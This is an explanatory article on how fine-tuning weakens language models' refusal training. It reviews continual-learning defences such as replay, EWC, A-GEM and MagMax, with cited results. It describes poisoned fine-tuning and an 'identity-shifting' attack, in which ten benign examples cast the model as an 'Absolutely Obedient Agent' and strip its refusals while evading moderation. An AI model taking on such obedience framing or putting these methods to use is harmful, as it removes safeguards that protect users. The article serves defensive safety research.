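# Using continual-learning methods to keep refusals and other safety behaviour during fine-tuning

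## What do fine-tuning, refusal training and continual learning mean here?

Developers who release a large language model as an assistant usually give it refusal training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. Their customers often want something narrower than a general assistant, so they fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning often makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the customer's examples contain nothing harmful. Continual learning is the study of how a neural network can learn new tasks without losing old ones, and researchers have borrowed several of its methods to preserve refusals during fine-tuning.

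The side effect can be large. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with a refusal as the answer. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to an average of 66.0% of the harmful prompts in three test sets.

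### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers later train it to refuse harmful requests, mostly with two techniques.

Supervised training uses prompts paired with desired responses, and makes the model more likely to give those responses. To train refusals, developers pair harmful requests with refusals. They usually also pair harmless requests that look harmful ("how do I kill a Python process?") with helpful answers, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse any request with an alarming word in it. Pairs of this second type made up the other half of Alssum and colleagues' safety set.

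Preference training starts with a rater marking the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to these ratings and train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

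The result is a safety-aligned model, meaning one that refuses harmful requests before the user fine-tunes it. Alssum and colleagues' model had only supervised training, on a fairly small dataset, so its refusals were probably easier to remove than those of a commercial assistant. In both, the refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, with no separate refusal module that fine-tuning could leave unchanged.

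### What a fine-tuning step does

Write $\theta$ for all the model's weights. For a user's examples, each with a prompt $u_i$ and a wanted answer $a_i$, fine-tuning lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{user}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid u_i; \theta),$$

which is small when the model gives the wanted answers a high probability. The user gradient $g_{\text{user}}$ is the direction in weight space that raises this loss fastest. One training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

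$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{user}},$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. (Practical optimisers rescale the step, but the idea is the same.)

Nothing in this loss refers to refusals. To see what happens to them, take a set of safety examples, compute the same kind of loss on it, and call it the safety loss $L_{\text{safe}}$. Its gradient is the safety gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$. After one user step,

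$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{user}}) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{user}}.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step on the user's data also lowers the safety loss. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and the safety loss is unchanged. If they point against each other, the product is negative and the safety loss rises, and the user's loss has no term to bring it back down.

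This formula is first-order: it treats the loss as having a constant slope and ignores its curvature, which is accurate only for very small steps. Fine-tuning takes many steps, so both the small pushes and the approximation's errors can add up. Alssum and colleagues, for example, trained on 5,000 mathematics problems three times in batches of five, for a total of 3,000 updates.

Most of the experiments on refusals use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer weights. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ beside it, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, up to a scaling factor. A square matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, the setting in Alssum and colleagues' experiment, the two thin matrices have 65,536 weights in total, about 0.4% as many. Freezing the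 original weights doesn't preserve the refusals, because the model's behaviour depends on the sum, which changes during training, and the 66.0% came from a LoRA run.

### Where the finding comes from

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, is the usual reference for the finding that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had already trained on safety data using supervised training and RLHF. They wrote 330 harmful test instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning.

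| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions), 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions), 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples damaged safety far more than fine-tuning on the whole Alpaca dataset. For Llama, five passes over the ten examples took five gradient steps. With Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, but more passes did not reliably do so.

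Training on data with no harmful examples, such as Alpaca, is benign fine-tuning. Training on data of which some share answers harmful requests is poisoned fine-tuning. The identity-shifting set sits awkwardly between them. In its ten conversations the model takes on the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carries out harmless tasks, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. By the definition the set is benign, yet every example in it rehearses obedience. (The test prompts also addressed the model by its new name, so the figures describe a model that still has its cue.)

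Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for why benign fine-tuning weakens safety. The model may forget its safety training, or helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. As a remedy, they tried mixing refusal examples into the user's data. Adding 500 examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%). Both rates are well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. They suggested continual-learning methods for future work.

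Both of those models are old now, but newer models show the same effect. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass of training on Dolly substantially raised the harmfulness of three newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals this much. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after training on GSM8K, but only 49.6% after the same recipe on Alpaca. The outcome depends on both the model and the data, so a method that looks protective with one combination may have been tested where fine-tuning would have done little damage anyway.

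### Continual learning and its three families of method

Continual learning trains one network on a sequence of tasks. Its central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task sharply reduces performance on an old one. The tasks share weights, so an update that improves performance on the new task can worsen it on the old one. Training on all the tasks at once would avoid this, but the old data are often unavailable or too large to reuse in full for every new task.

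Researchers describe the difficulty of continual learning as a tension between stability (keeping what the network has learned) and plasticity (being able to learn more). Either is easy to achieve alone. Freezing a network prevents forgetting but also stops it from learning, while ordinary fine-tuning lets it learn new tasks but does little to preserve what it learned before.

Penalties on weight change are terms added to the training loss that grow as weights move away from their old values, and they grow faster for weights that matter more to the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, the best known of these methods, estimates each weight's importance from its Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's output probabilities change when that weight changes.

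Gradient constraints change the training step itself. Gradient projection removes the part of an update that lies along directions the old task depends on. Gradient surgery is a version of this that applies only when the gradients of the old and new tasks conflict.

Replay stores some examples from the old task in a replay buffer and mixes them into training on the new task. The model can train on the stored answers, or it can use distillation to learn to match the old model's logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) on the same examples.

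The boundaries are loose. Some gradient methods need a buffer too, since they have to compute the old task's gradient from something.

### The provider, the user and the two tasks

Alssum and colleagues, who compared several of these methods on refusals, describe the setting that most of this work assumes. A provider holds the safety-aligned model, has a small set of safety examples (typically a few hundred), and controls the training procedure. A user supplies the data. The provider then hosts the fine-tuned model and is responsible for its outputs. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is winding down, still works this way, according to *Supervised fine-tuning*. The customer uploads at least ten examples, and OpenAI trains on them, tests the new model in 13 safety categories, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail.

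Providers can and do screen the data instead, but screening doesn't help with benign fine-tuning, where the data contains nothing harmful to catch. In 2023 it also missed much of the plainly harmful data. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful answers through OpenAI's moderation tool, it flagged only 21. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught all 100, so better screening was possible, but both missed the identity-shifting examples. Providers therefore have reason to want a training procedure that tolerates some bad data. The harmful fraction (called the poison ratio or harmful ratio in papers) is the share of the user's examples that comply with harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues set it at 10% in their main poisoned experiments.

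The setting leaves out users who download a model's weights and want to remove its refusals. These users control the training procedure, so they can switch the protection off. For open-weight models, these methods can do little more than help well-meaning users avoid losing safety behaviour by accident.

Within the setting, the translation into continual learning is short. Safety training is task 1 and the user's data are task 2. The provider starts from weights $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ and looks for new weights $\theta^*$ that do well on the user's task while

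$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}}).$$

If the user's data are benign, one model can do both tasks, since solving mathematics problems and refusing to help with fraud involve different prompts. If the data are poisoned, some of the user's examples show compliance with the kind of prompt that the model should refuse under task 1. A model that fits all of task 2 and generalises to new prompts therefore fails task 1.

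### Two measures of safety

The safety loss is convenient for training but a poor final test, because it measures the probability the model assigns to particular stored refusals, and a model can refuse just as well with different wording. Researchers therefore generate answers with the model and have a judge, usually another language model, label them.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and researchers measure its rate on harmless prompts that look harmful.

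ASR alone can make a method look better than it is, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Real training runs can move a model a long way in that direction. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) replayed written safe responses while training Mistral-7B on a series of tasks. The model's ASR ended an average of 51.1 points below the original model's, but its over-refusal on their harder test set ended 53.4 points above the original's.

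A provider also has to measure how well the model does the user's task, because leaving the weights untouched would keep both safety measures the same without teaching the model anything. ASR figures from different papers are hard to compare. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the top harmfulness score, while Alssum and colleagues used different prompts and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the answers.

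The second measure also shows that fine-tuning can weaken safety mostly by making a model refuse less in general. When Heimann and Jacob trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, its accuracy on the mathematics rose from 58.2% to 68.4%. Its refusals of harmful prompts fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, which made it about four times as likely not to refuse a harmful request, and its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 19.8% to 7.3%. The gap between the two refusal rates, a rough gauge of how well the model tells the two kinds of prompt apart, barely changed, from 75.7 to 73.7 points.

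## Is losing refusals the same thing as forgetting a task?

Losing refusals during later training fits the definition of catastrophic forgetting, and Alssum and colleagues explicitly treat it this way before trying continual-learning methods on refusals. But whether those methods suit the problem also depends on how the refusals are lost. Elastic weight consolidation and gradient projection are designed to stop new training from overwriting what the old task stored in the weights. If the model can still refuse but has stopped doing so, or if training pulls it back towards its behaviour before safety training, other remedies may work better or take less compute.

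### Models lose safety training more easily than task training

Some of the evidence that losing refusals is a form of forgetting comes from an experiment on training order. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then a capability task, and compared this with the reverse order. The capability tasks were school science questions and two sets of common-sense questions. The safety tasks were labelling statements about demographic groups as toxic or not, answering questions that probe for social bias, and replying gracefully when someone objects to an unsafe remark.

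In all nine pairings, the model forgot more when the safety task came first. Accuracy on safety tasks fell by an average of 17.9 points after later capability training, while accuracy on capability tasks fell by an average of 3.8 points after later safety training. Accuracy fell most on the bias questions, from about 98% to 51% after training on common-sense questions.

If losing refusals is a form of forgetting, later training should erode safety training, and it did. But safety tasks should suffer more than others only under some further assumption. Ung and colleagues suggest one, that the loss on safety tasks curves more sharply around the trained weights. The format of the answers may matter too. After training on yes/no questions, the model labelled toxic statements with 53% accuracy, about chance for a two-way choice, while the free-text safety task never lost more than 4.4 points.

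None of these tasks involves refusing requests. Ung and colleagues chose a base model because refusals would have complicated the comparison, so their result supports the diagnosis only by analogy. They found that retraining on 5% of the safety data nearly restored the original accuracy, which is surprisingly little data if the model had lost the ability.

### The ability may survive while its use breaks down

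In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this kind of loss "spurious forgetting", meaning that the model keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the task. They repeated the identity-shifting attack of Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-Chat, and the share of harmful prompts the model handled safely fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained the attacked model for ten passes on ten refusals that the original model had written, and the share rose to about 99%.

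Ten examples seem far too few to re-teach everything safety training taught. But this score counts only harmful prompts, so a model that learned to refuse everything would also score well.

Zheng and colleagues' controlled experiment, on facts, doesn't have this problem. They trained a small model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts were still there, they retrained the model on questions about half of the old material and tested it on the other half. Retraining could not have supplied the missing answers, yet accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it still reached 96% when they retrained from the end of the second task.

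Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for the same thing inside models that had stopped refusing. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised ASR from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%. For a harmful prompt $x$, they read out the model's scores for the first word of its answer at each layer $\ell$ and computed a margin:

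$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(x)_t - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(x)_t,$$

where $z_\ell(x)_t$ is the logit of token $t$, $R$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals and $C$ a set typical of compliance. A positive margin favours refusal. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. Simply starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut ASR by 50% without any change to the weights.

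Guo and colleagues also compared training sets chosen for high conflict with the safety gradient, for low conflict, and at random. All three damaged refusals to a similar degree. So strong gradient conflict can cause the damage but isn't necessary for it, and a method that acts only when it detects strong conflict could miss harmful training sets.

Harmful data may do deeper damage than harmless data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples steadily weakened the internal directions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses for refusal, and concludes that generic forgetting alone doesn't adequately explain the loss of refusals. This doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, who used harmless examples.

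The same training run can also both hide and erase knowledge. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two groups of facts and then on new facts whose answers resembled only one group's. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered with no further training on it, and then slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift of all the old facts' internal representations in the same direction, and subtracting that shift reversed the collapse. The later decline came from small, lasting changes to individual facts. If refusals behave like facts, which Palit and colleagues did not test, a short fine-tuning run should mostly hide them and a long one should start to erase them.

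### Does fine-tuning pull a model back towards pre-training?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a different explanation, which they call elasticity. Pre-training uses vastly more data than safety training, and they argue that a disturbed model therefore tends to keep its pre-training behaviour and give up its alignment. Treating a language model as a compressor of its training data, they derive a relation that holds up to constant factors:

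$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{align}}|\,\Delta_{\text{align}}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is how much further the model's output distribution moves from that dataset when a small amount of new data arrives. The paper compares this to two springs in series, where the softer spring stretches more. If the pre-training set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data.

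The theorem concerns a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas a user's fine-tuning run uses only the new one, so its relevance depends on the experiments. In one, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive points of a fine-tuning run and trained each on answers from another. Training towards an earlier model gave a lower loss than training towards a later one in all 27 comparisons, though the smallest gap was only 0.0002. In another, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started safer, but their safety declined faster. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

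Unsafe answers would push any model towards unsafe behaviour, so this second experiment can't establish that harmless data pulls a model back as well. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested harmless data directly. For every example in Dolly they computed the size of its gradient at the safety-aligned model:

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta \log p(a_i \mid u_i; \theta_{\text{safe}}) \rVert.$$

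A large gradient $G_i$ generally means that the target answer is far from what the model would have written. Fine-tuning used either the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. The attack success rate (ASR) for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the large-gradient examples, 12.7% with the random ones and 5.8% with the near-median ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same ordering.

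Large gradients might weaken refusals simply because they move the weights further, whatever the direction. To test this, Bach and colleagues capped the gradients during a run over four datasets. For Qwen-2.5, the average attack success rate was 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.2% with capping, and 10.2% with selecting moderate examples. These results support their argument, but the cap is a fairly weak control because their optimiser rescales the steps anyway.

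Their evidence that the movement is specifically towards pre-training is weaker still. Models trained on large-gradient examples did produce outputs closer to the pre-trained model's, but these examples were mostly short answers. Learning to give short answers would undo some of an assistant's chatty style whether or not it affected refusals. When they compared gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pre-trained ones, they found modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers. The practical finding about which examples do damage is therefore better supported than the elastic explanation for it.

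### Similar data and shared features

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) safety-aligned versions of Llama 2 using safety examples whose internal representations were either most or least similar to those of the user's data. Before fine-tuning, the 7B versions aligned with 5,000 safety examples both gave harmful answers about 7% of the time. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 44.7% for the version with similar safety data and 39.7% for the version with dissimilar data. The largest gap they report between similar and dissimilar versions is 10.33 percentage points.

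The effect is modest and has exceptions. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the 7B version with dissimilar safety data did slightly worse (69.7% against 67.0%). The amount of safety data seems to matter at least as much as its similarity, since using all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples lowered the rate after training on Alpaca to 32.3%.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples that closely resemble one another can weaken safety more than fine-tuning on harmful ones. Hsiung and colleagues took the 7B model trained on all the safety data and fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples in list format, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 3.3% to 69.7%. One hundred harmful question-and-answer pairs raised it to 64.0%, although in the 13B model the harmful pairs had the larger effect. The effect isn't limited to lists, since the examples that weakened safety most in Bach and colleagues'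 work were mostly terse answers.

The effect of similarity is compatible with ordinary forgetting, because tasks are more likely to interfere with each other when they rely on the same internal features.

### How quickly should refusals come back?

The explanations lead to different expectations about repair, and to different remedies.

| Explanation | Speed of restoration | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|
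| Training overwrites the ability | Slow, needing much of the original safety data | Protect important weights or directions, or replay throughout |
| The ability survives but goes unused | Fast, from a handful of refusals | Light replay or a brief repair afterwards, or freezing the layers where the disturbance starts |
| Elasticity | Harder than the loss, and easily undone again | More safety data, cleaner pre-training data, or leaving out large-gradient examples |
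| Similar data interfere | No clear prediction | Choose safety data, or an already aligned model, unlike the user's data |

Lost refusals can be restored very quickly. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 95.5%. Ten passes over one refusal, which an optimisation procedure had selected from 256 candidates, lowered the ASR to 0.0%. The same repair also lowered the ASR of Mistral-7B after harmless training on GSM8K, from 29.4% to 16.4%. It reduced mathematics accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the model was not simply refusing everything.

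This is hard to reconcile with fine-tuning having completely overwritten the refusals. It also counts against a strong version of elasticity, in which realigning a model should be harder than undoing its alignment, although these models may have gone only part of the way back to their pretrained behaviour. Fine-tuning the repaired models again would be a better test, since elasticity implies that they should lose their refusals just as easily the second time.

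The evidence on remedies supports the same conclusion, though much of it comes from the biography experiment. In that experiment, accuracy on the old questions was 11.2% after plain training on the second task. It was 13.5% with elastic weight consolidation, 13.3% with the better version of gradient projection, up to 44.2% with the bottom layers frozen, and 76.9% with 20% of the old data replayed. Zheng and colleagues found that the Fisher information poorly identified the layers where the disturbance began, and that the harmful direction varied from run to run, so a direction saved in advance was a poor guide.

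Freezing the bottom six layers also helped preserve refusals, cutting the identity-shifting attack's success rate on harmful prompts from 99.8% to 1.2%. But that attack uses only ten examples and has no real task to learn, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much freezing would hinder learning in ordinary fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues traced the switch from refusal to compliance mainly to the final layer. Both findings could be right, because small shifts in early layers can accumulate and take effect later, but it would be risky to choose which layers to freeze from either result alone.

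### Where refusal differs from an ordinary old task

Fine-tuning can move the boundary between the requests a model refuses and those it answers without removing its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose fine-tuning raises the compliance score by the same amount for every prompt. Every margin, as defined above, then falls, and the model complies with the harmful prompts whose margins cross zero, but it still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Heimann and Jacob's GSM8K result looks much like this: refusals of both kinds of prompt fell while the gap between them barely changed. Such a shift would also explain why one refusal can repair so much, since it only has to raise the margins again.

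Strengthening refusals too much causes over-refusal, which attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure. A mathematics task has no such opposite error, because higher accuracy is always better. Mistral's ASR after the one-example repair (16.4%) was well below its value before any fine-tuning (23.6%), so the repair did more than restore the old behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary tasks but not harmless prompts that look harmful, so it is unclear whether Mistral got better at recognising harmful requests or just refused more often. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples makes models reject harmless queries. The stored safety examples, like the original safety training, therefore need to include both harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer.

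Fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviour more for some kinds of request than for others. When Ung and colleagues trained a model to label toxic statements and then trained it on a capability task, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever capability task they used. Across their experiments, the worst-affected group lost up to 10.1 points more than the average. A provider that tracks only an overall safety score could miss a large failure on one kind of request.

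Finally, poisoned data contradict the model's earlier training to refuse, whereas a second set of facts doesn't normally contradict the first. Preserving refusals when the data are poisoned therefore means deliberately not learning part of the new task.

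## What happened when standard continual-learning methods were tested on refusals?

Alssum and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing six continual-learning methods on the same fine-tuning tasks. On harmless data, four of the six kept nearly all refusals. The researchers then tried three methods on data containing harmful examples, and one of the best performers on harmless data did much worse.

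### How the comparison worked

Alssum and colleagues started with base models, which have had no safety training from their makers, and took their safety examples from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Most of the results are for Llama 2 7B. Besides GSM8K mathematics, the user tasks were labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative (5,000 examples from the SST2 dataset) and writing Python code (10,000 examples). Methods that replay or otherwise use safety examples had a buffer 5% the size of the user's dataset, which meant 250 examples each for mathematics and reviews and 500 for code.

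Each ASR is an average over three sets of harmful prompts: AdvBench, the 330 instructions by Qi and colleagues, and DirectHarm4 from *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024). The answers were judged by Llama Guard 3, which tends to overcount harmful ones. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues ran it on 1,040 responses, of which a human annotator had labelled 48 as successful attacks. It missed 3 of the 48 and counted 20 other responses as successful. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), it agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and its five errors were all safe answers that it labelled harmful. It is therefore unlikely to have missed many harmful answers where the ASR is very low, but a gap of a few tenths of a point between two methods means little.

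The six methods were:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) applies its Fisher-weighted penalty to changes away from the safety-aligned weights.
- MagMax fine-tunes as usual, then merges the weights from before and after the user's training.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's last hidden states (the activations from which it computes its logits) close to those of the safety-aligned model, using only the user's examples.
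- A-GEM applies gradient surgery, using a safety gradient computed on stored examples.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) replays stored safety examples and penalises the squared difference between the model's logits and those of the safety-aligned model.
- Refresh Learning replays stored refusals, and computes each training step from weights that it has briefly pushed in the wrong direction.

### Results on harmless data

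The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. Task scores are the percentage of mathematics problems solved, review sentences labelled correctly, or programming problems solved at the first attempt (pass@1).

| Method | Maths: ASR | Maths: score | Reviews: ASR | Reviews: score | Code: ASR | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
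| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

The three methods with a buffer kept the attack success rate below 1% on mathematics and code. These are the informative tasks, because plain training on film reviews did little damage.

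The methods differed in how much they reduced task performance. EWC cut the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%, or from 34 to 14 of the 164 problems. MagMax also scored much lower on code, and Refresh Learning lost 8.1 points on reviews. The mathematics test had 500 problems, so a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. A-GEM matched plain fine-tuning on reviews and code, so it is arguably at least as good as DER on harmless data, although Alssum and colleagues favour DER overall.

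EWC also did poorly in a second test, when Bach and colleagues included it in their run over four harmless datasets. It lowered the average ASR on AdvBench across the four stages from 36.7% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 14.1% for Qwen3-4B. On HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, Llama's ASR was slightly higher with EWC than without it (31.0% against 27.8%).

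The same experiments cast some doubt on LwF. Bach and colleagues also tried a close relative of it, a penalty on the divergence between the output probabilities of the fine-tuned and aligned models. It made almost no difference (33.5% for Qwen2.5, 43.6% for Llama-3.1 and 17.8% for Qwen3). The two penalties act on different quantities and may have had very different strengths, so this isn't a failed replication. But it suggests that staying close to the old model on the user's data doesn't reliably preserve refusals.

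### MagMax: merging after training

MagMax leaves the fine-tuning itself alone. Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues (2024), in *MagMax*, developed it for image classifiers that learn a series of tasks, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. Write $\theta_0$ for the base weights, $\theta_1$ for the weights after safety training and $\theta_2$ for the weights after the user's training. MagMax computes how far each stage has moved from the base,

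$$\Delta_1 = \theta_1 - \theta_0, \qquad \Delta_2 = \theta_2 - \theta_0,$$

and for each individual weight $i$ it keeps whichever change is larger in absolute value:

$$\theta_{\text{merged},i} = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda\, \Delta_{t^*,i}, \qquad t^* = \arg\max_{t} |\Delta_{t,i}|.$$

The scaling factor $\lambda$ shrinks the merged change. Marczak and colleagues set it to 0.5.

Suppose, ignoring $\lambda$, that safety training raised a weight to 0.3 above its base value. If the user's training then lowers it to 0.1 above base, MagMax restores the 0.3. If the user's training instead moves it to 0.5 above base or 0.4 below, MagMax keeps the new value, and in the second case the safety change is lost. MagMax therefore repairs only partial reversals of safety training. The merged model keeps any damage from weights that moved further in the direction of safety training, or that safety training had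 barely changed.

Marczak and colleagues expected the rule to work for two reasons. First, the largest changes seem to account for most of what a model learns. When they kept only the largest 20% of the changes from training on an image dataset, the model did about as well as with all of them. Second, training the tasks in sequence reduced the number of weights that different tasks changed in opposite directions. Across 14 image-classification settings, MagMax averaged 74.5% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for LwF and 70.8% for EWC.

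That ranking didn't carry over to refusals, where LwF did far better than MagMax on mathematics. One likely reason is which stage the merged weights come from. In Marczak and colleagues' experiments, more of them came from the later stages, which did little harm because the later models retained much of what they had learned on earlier tasks. But after training on GSM8K, the later model answered 66% of harmful prompts, so a merge that took many of its weights from that model would keep much of the damage. The scaling factor may also explain part of the loss on code, since a value below 1 shrinks what the model learned from the user as well as what it learned about safety.

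### Refresh Learning: unlearning before each step

Refresh Learning comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning*, who argue that continual-learning methods hold on to too much old detail and so leave too little room for new tasks. It is an add-on to other methods, and makes two moves on each batch. The "unlearning" move goes uphill on the training loss $L$:

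$$\theta' = \theta + \gamma F^{-1} \nabla L(\theta) + \text{noise},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the move and $F$ is the Fisher information on the old task, here safety. Dividing by $F$ means that weights important to safety move little and unimportant ones move a lot. The noise, which has the same weighting, keeps the method from always testing the same point. The "relearning" move then takes an ordinary training step from the original weights, but with the gradient measured at the disturbed ones:

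$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta').$$

The model therefore never really unlearns anything. It only checks what the loss looks like a little way uphill. Ignoring the noise, the loss there is approximately

$$L(\theta') \approx L(\theta) + \gamma\, \nabla L(\theta)^{\top} F^{-1} \nabla L(\theta).$$

The extra term is large where the loss is steep, so training favours flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Wang and colleagues prove a result of this kind and note that models in flat regions tend to do better on new examples.

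Refresh Learning had the lowest ASR on all three harmless tasks, probably mostly because of replay. When Wang and colleagues added unlearning and relearning to plain replay on a set of images split into five tasks, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.9%. When they added them to a version of EWC, which has no replay, it rose only from 19.5% to 20.4%. Alssum and colleagues did not run plain replay on harmless data, so their results don't show how much the unlearning added to the protection of refusals. Unlearning also slows training. Wang and colleagues measured about 80% more training time in one setting, even with unlearning on only every second step.

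### When a tenth of the data is harmful

For the poisoned runs, Alssum and colleagues replaced 10% of the user's examples with harmful questions and compliant answers from the BeaverTails dataset. In the mathematics run this meant 500 harmful examples, twice the 250 safety examples stored in the buffer. They tested only DER, A-GEM and LwF, which had looked the most balanced, and left out EWC, MagMax and Refresh Learning.

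They also ran three existing defences. SafeInstr mixes written safety examples into the user's data, which is plain replay. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and training on the user's data, with a penalty that limits how far the weights drift in between. SafeLoRA, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe it, projects weight updates onto a subspace derived from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights.

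The table shows ASR and over-refusal for Llama 2 7B. A dash means that they reported no over-refusal figure.

| Method | ASR: maths | ASR: reviews | ASR: code | Over-refusal: maths | Over-refusal: reviews | Over-refusal: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4 | 72.4 | 35.5 | – | – | – |
| A-GEM | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 | – | – | – |
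| SafeInstr | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 | – | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
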